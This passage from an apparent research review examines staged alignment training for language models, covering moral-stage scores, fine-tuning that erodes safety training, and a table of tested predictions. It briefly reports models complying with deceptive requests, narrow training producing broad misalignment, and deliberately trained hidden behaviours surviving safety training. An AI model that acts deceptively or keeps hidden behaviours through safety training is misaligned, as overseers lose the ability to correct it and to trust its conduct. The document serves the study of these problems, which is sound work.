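The models in Endo's study already scored between 4.5 and 5.1 before training, higher than most adults. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 13 models answering six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They placed 86% of the models' answers at stages 5 and 6 and only 10% at stage 4, compared with about half of human answers at stage 4. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

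Kasat and colleagues used AI judges to assign the stages, and these might score talk of rights and dignity too highly. But Endo's human reviewers gave similar scores, although the dilemmas were different. GPT-4o averaged 5.2 in one study and 4.9 in the other, and Qwen3-32B averaged 5.0 and 4.8.

Each model reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. Kohlberg would have taken such consistency in a person as strong evidence of a structured whole. Kasat and colleagues see it as a sign that the models use the same moral vocabulary for every problem. This seems the better explanation, partly because some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of stage 3 or 4. The consistency is also less remarkable because nearly all the scores fell on two of the six stages. A high score may show only that alignment training worked as intended, since it rewards talk of harm and human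 rights.

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, avoid part of this difficulty by treating a stage as a property of the text, not of its writer. They used the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages, which describe how adults make sense of their experience. A language model wrote answers in the voice of people at different stages. Twelve models then classified these answers, and three, including the model that had written them, identified every intended stage. Human answers were much harder to classify, and three trained raters agreed unanimously on the stage of only 23 of 83 people. Models evidently produce clearer signs of a stage than people do, perhaps because their training data included descriptions of the stages.

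Llama3-70B scored 5.6 after Endo's training and still complied with 35 of the 40 deceptive requests. So someone who used stage scores as a capability gate would learn little about how a model behaves.

### What later training undoes

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the user does not intend it. They later found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response, such as the opening of a refusal.

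Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered a more general explanation in 2025. As *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises it, fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a small data set more than what it learned from a large one. Alignment data are tiny compared with pretraining data, so an aligned model tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. On this account, the amount of training behind a behaviour would matter more than its place in the training sequence.

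Betley and colleagues showed that later training on a narrow task, writing insecure code, can make a model misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on their documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect it from this effect.

The 2026 work suggests some ways to make alignment more durable. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly training discouraged each part of an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect of their full method was 2.7 times that of ordinary DPO, so the training affected much more than the opening words. But they did not fine-tune the models on something else afterward, so we don't know whether the deeper effect lasts longer. Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through harmless later training.

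An experiment to test the argument from stages would give models the same lessons in different orders, then the same unrelated training. Sam and colleagues came close with their mathematics test, but their models received different numbers of lessons. Lu and colleagues came closer with their safety text, whose effects lasted better when it came later, at least in models without much previous training.

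### How the predictions fared

The research on children suggested five predictions about staged alignment training, each with a result that would count against it. "Untested" here means nobody has run the comparison needed to test the prediction, even if there is some evidence for or against it.

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct transfers unevenly between domains | Supported | Harmful responses varied widely between subjects after the same training |
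| Passing a gate depends on wording and threshold | Untested | Ordinary tests behave this way, but no study varied a real gate |
| Earlier behaviour remains available | Untested | Nobody compared relearning with learning for the first time |
| Different orders give similar results | Contradicted | Sorting examples and moving safety text both affected later behaviour |
| A recipe loses much of its advantage elsewhere | Untested | The best recipe was not tuned on a single model |

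The evidence on transfer comes mainly from Kumar and colleagues. After ordinary DPO, models gave harmful responses to 7% of requests involving hatred, harassment or violence, but to 36% of those involving fraud. Hatred, harassment and violence made up 27% of the training requests and fraud only 2.5%, so the gap probably reflects the choice of examples rather than anything resembling child development. The full method reduced harmful responses by about three-quarters in both well-covered and neglected subjects. Tice and colleagues found much more even transfer, with a gain of 36 points on situations their documents covered and 34 on others, but all their questions had the same format and concerned similar risks.

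A small change in a gate's threshold could change which models pass. By Kasat and colleagues' scores, all 13 models would pass a gate that required an average stage of 5.0, but six would fail if it required 5.3. Nobody proposed such a gate, however. A fair test would use a gate that a developer relies on and try many reasonable wordings.

Ji and colleagues describe models drifting back towards pretraining, which fits the prediction about earlier behaviour. So does a finding cited in *Beyond Safe Data*, that hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model can survive later safety training. Tice and colleagues' result fits less well, because their model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. None of these studies measured how quickly a model relearns an earlier behaviour.

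The prediction about order is the hardest to score. Bhandari and colleagues' results fit it, with differences of less than four points. But Kumar and colleagues' sorted examples did better than random ones with all three models, and Lu and colleagues' models lost fewer of their refusals during DPO when the safety text came last. No lesson in these experiments was an obvious prerequisite for another. A fair test would also require the sorted models to finish with a mixed review, which they did not, so the four-point gain could shrink. The successful orders have little in common with each other or with Kohlberg's stages.

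Kumar and colleagues' full method reduced harmful responses by 8 points on Llama, 25 on Qwen and 8 on Yi. They chose the number of phases by looking at all three models, so these results don't show whether the advantage would carry over to a new model. They also tried the method on a second data set about four times as large. The advantage persisted, at 35 points on Qwen and 7 on Llama, although the research on children had suggested that a change of data would reduce it most. The second data set came from the same research group as much of the first, and results on unrelated data might be less favourable.
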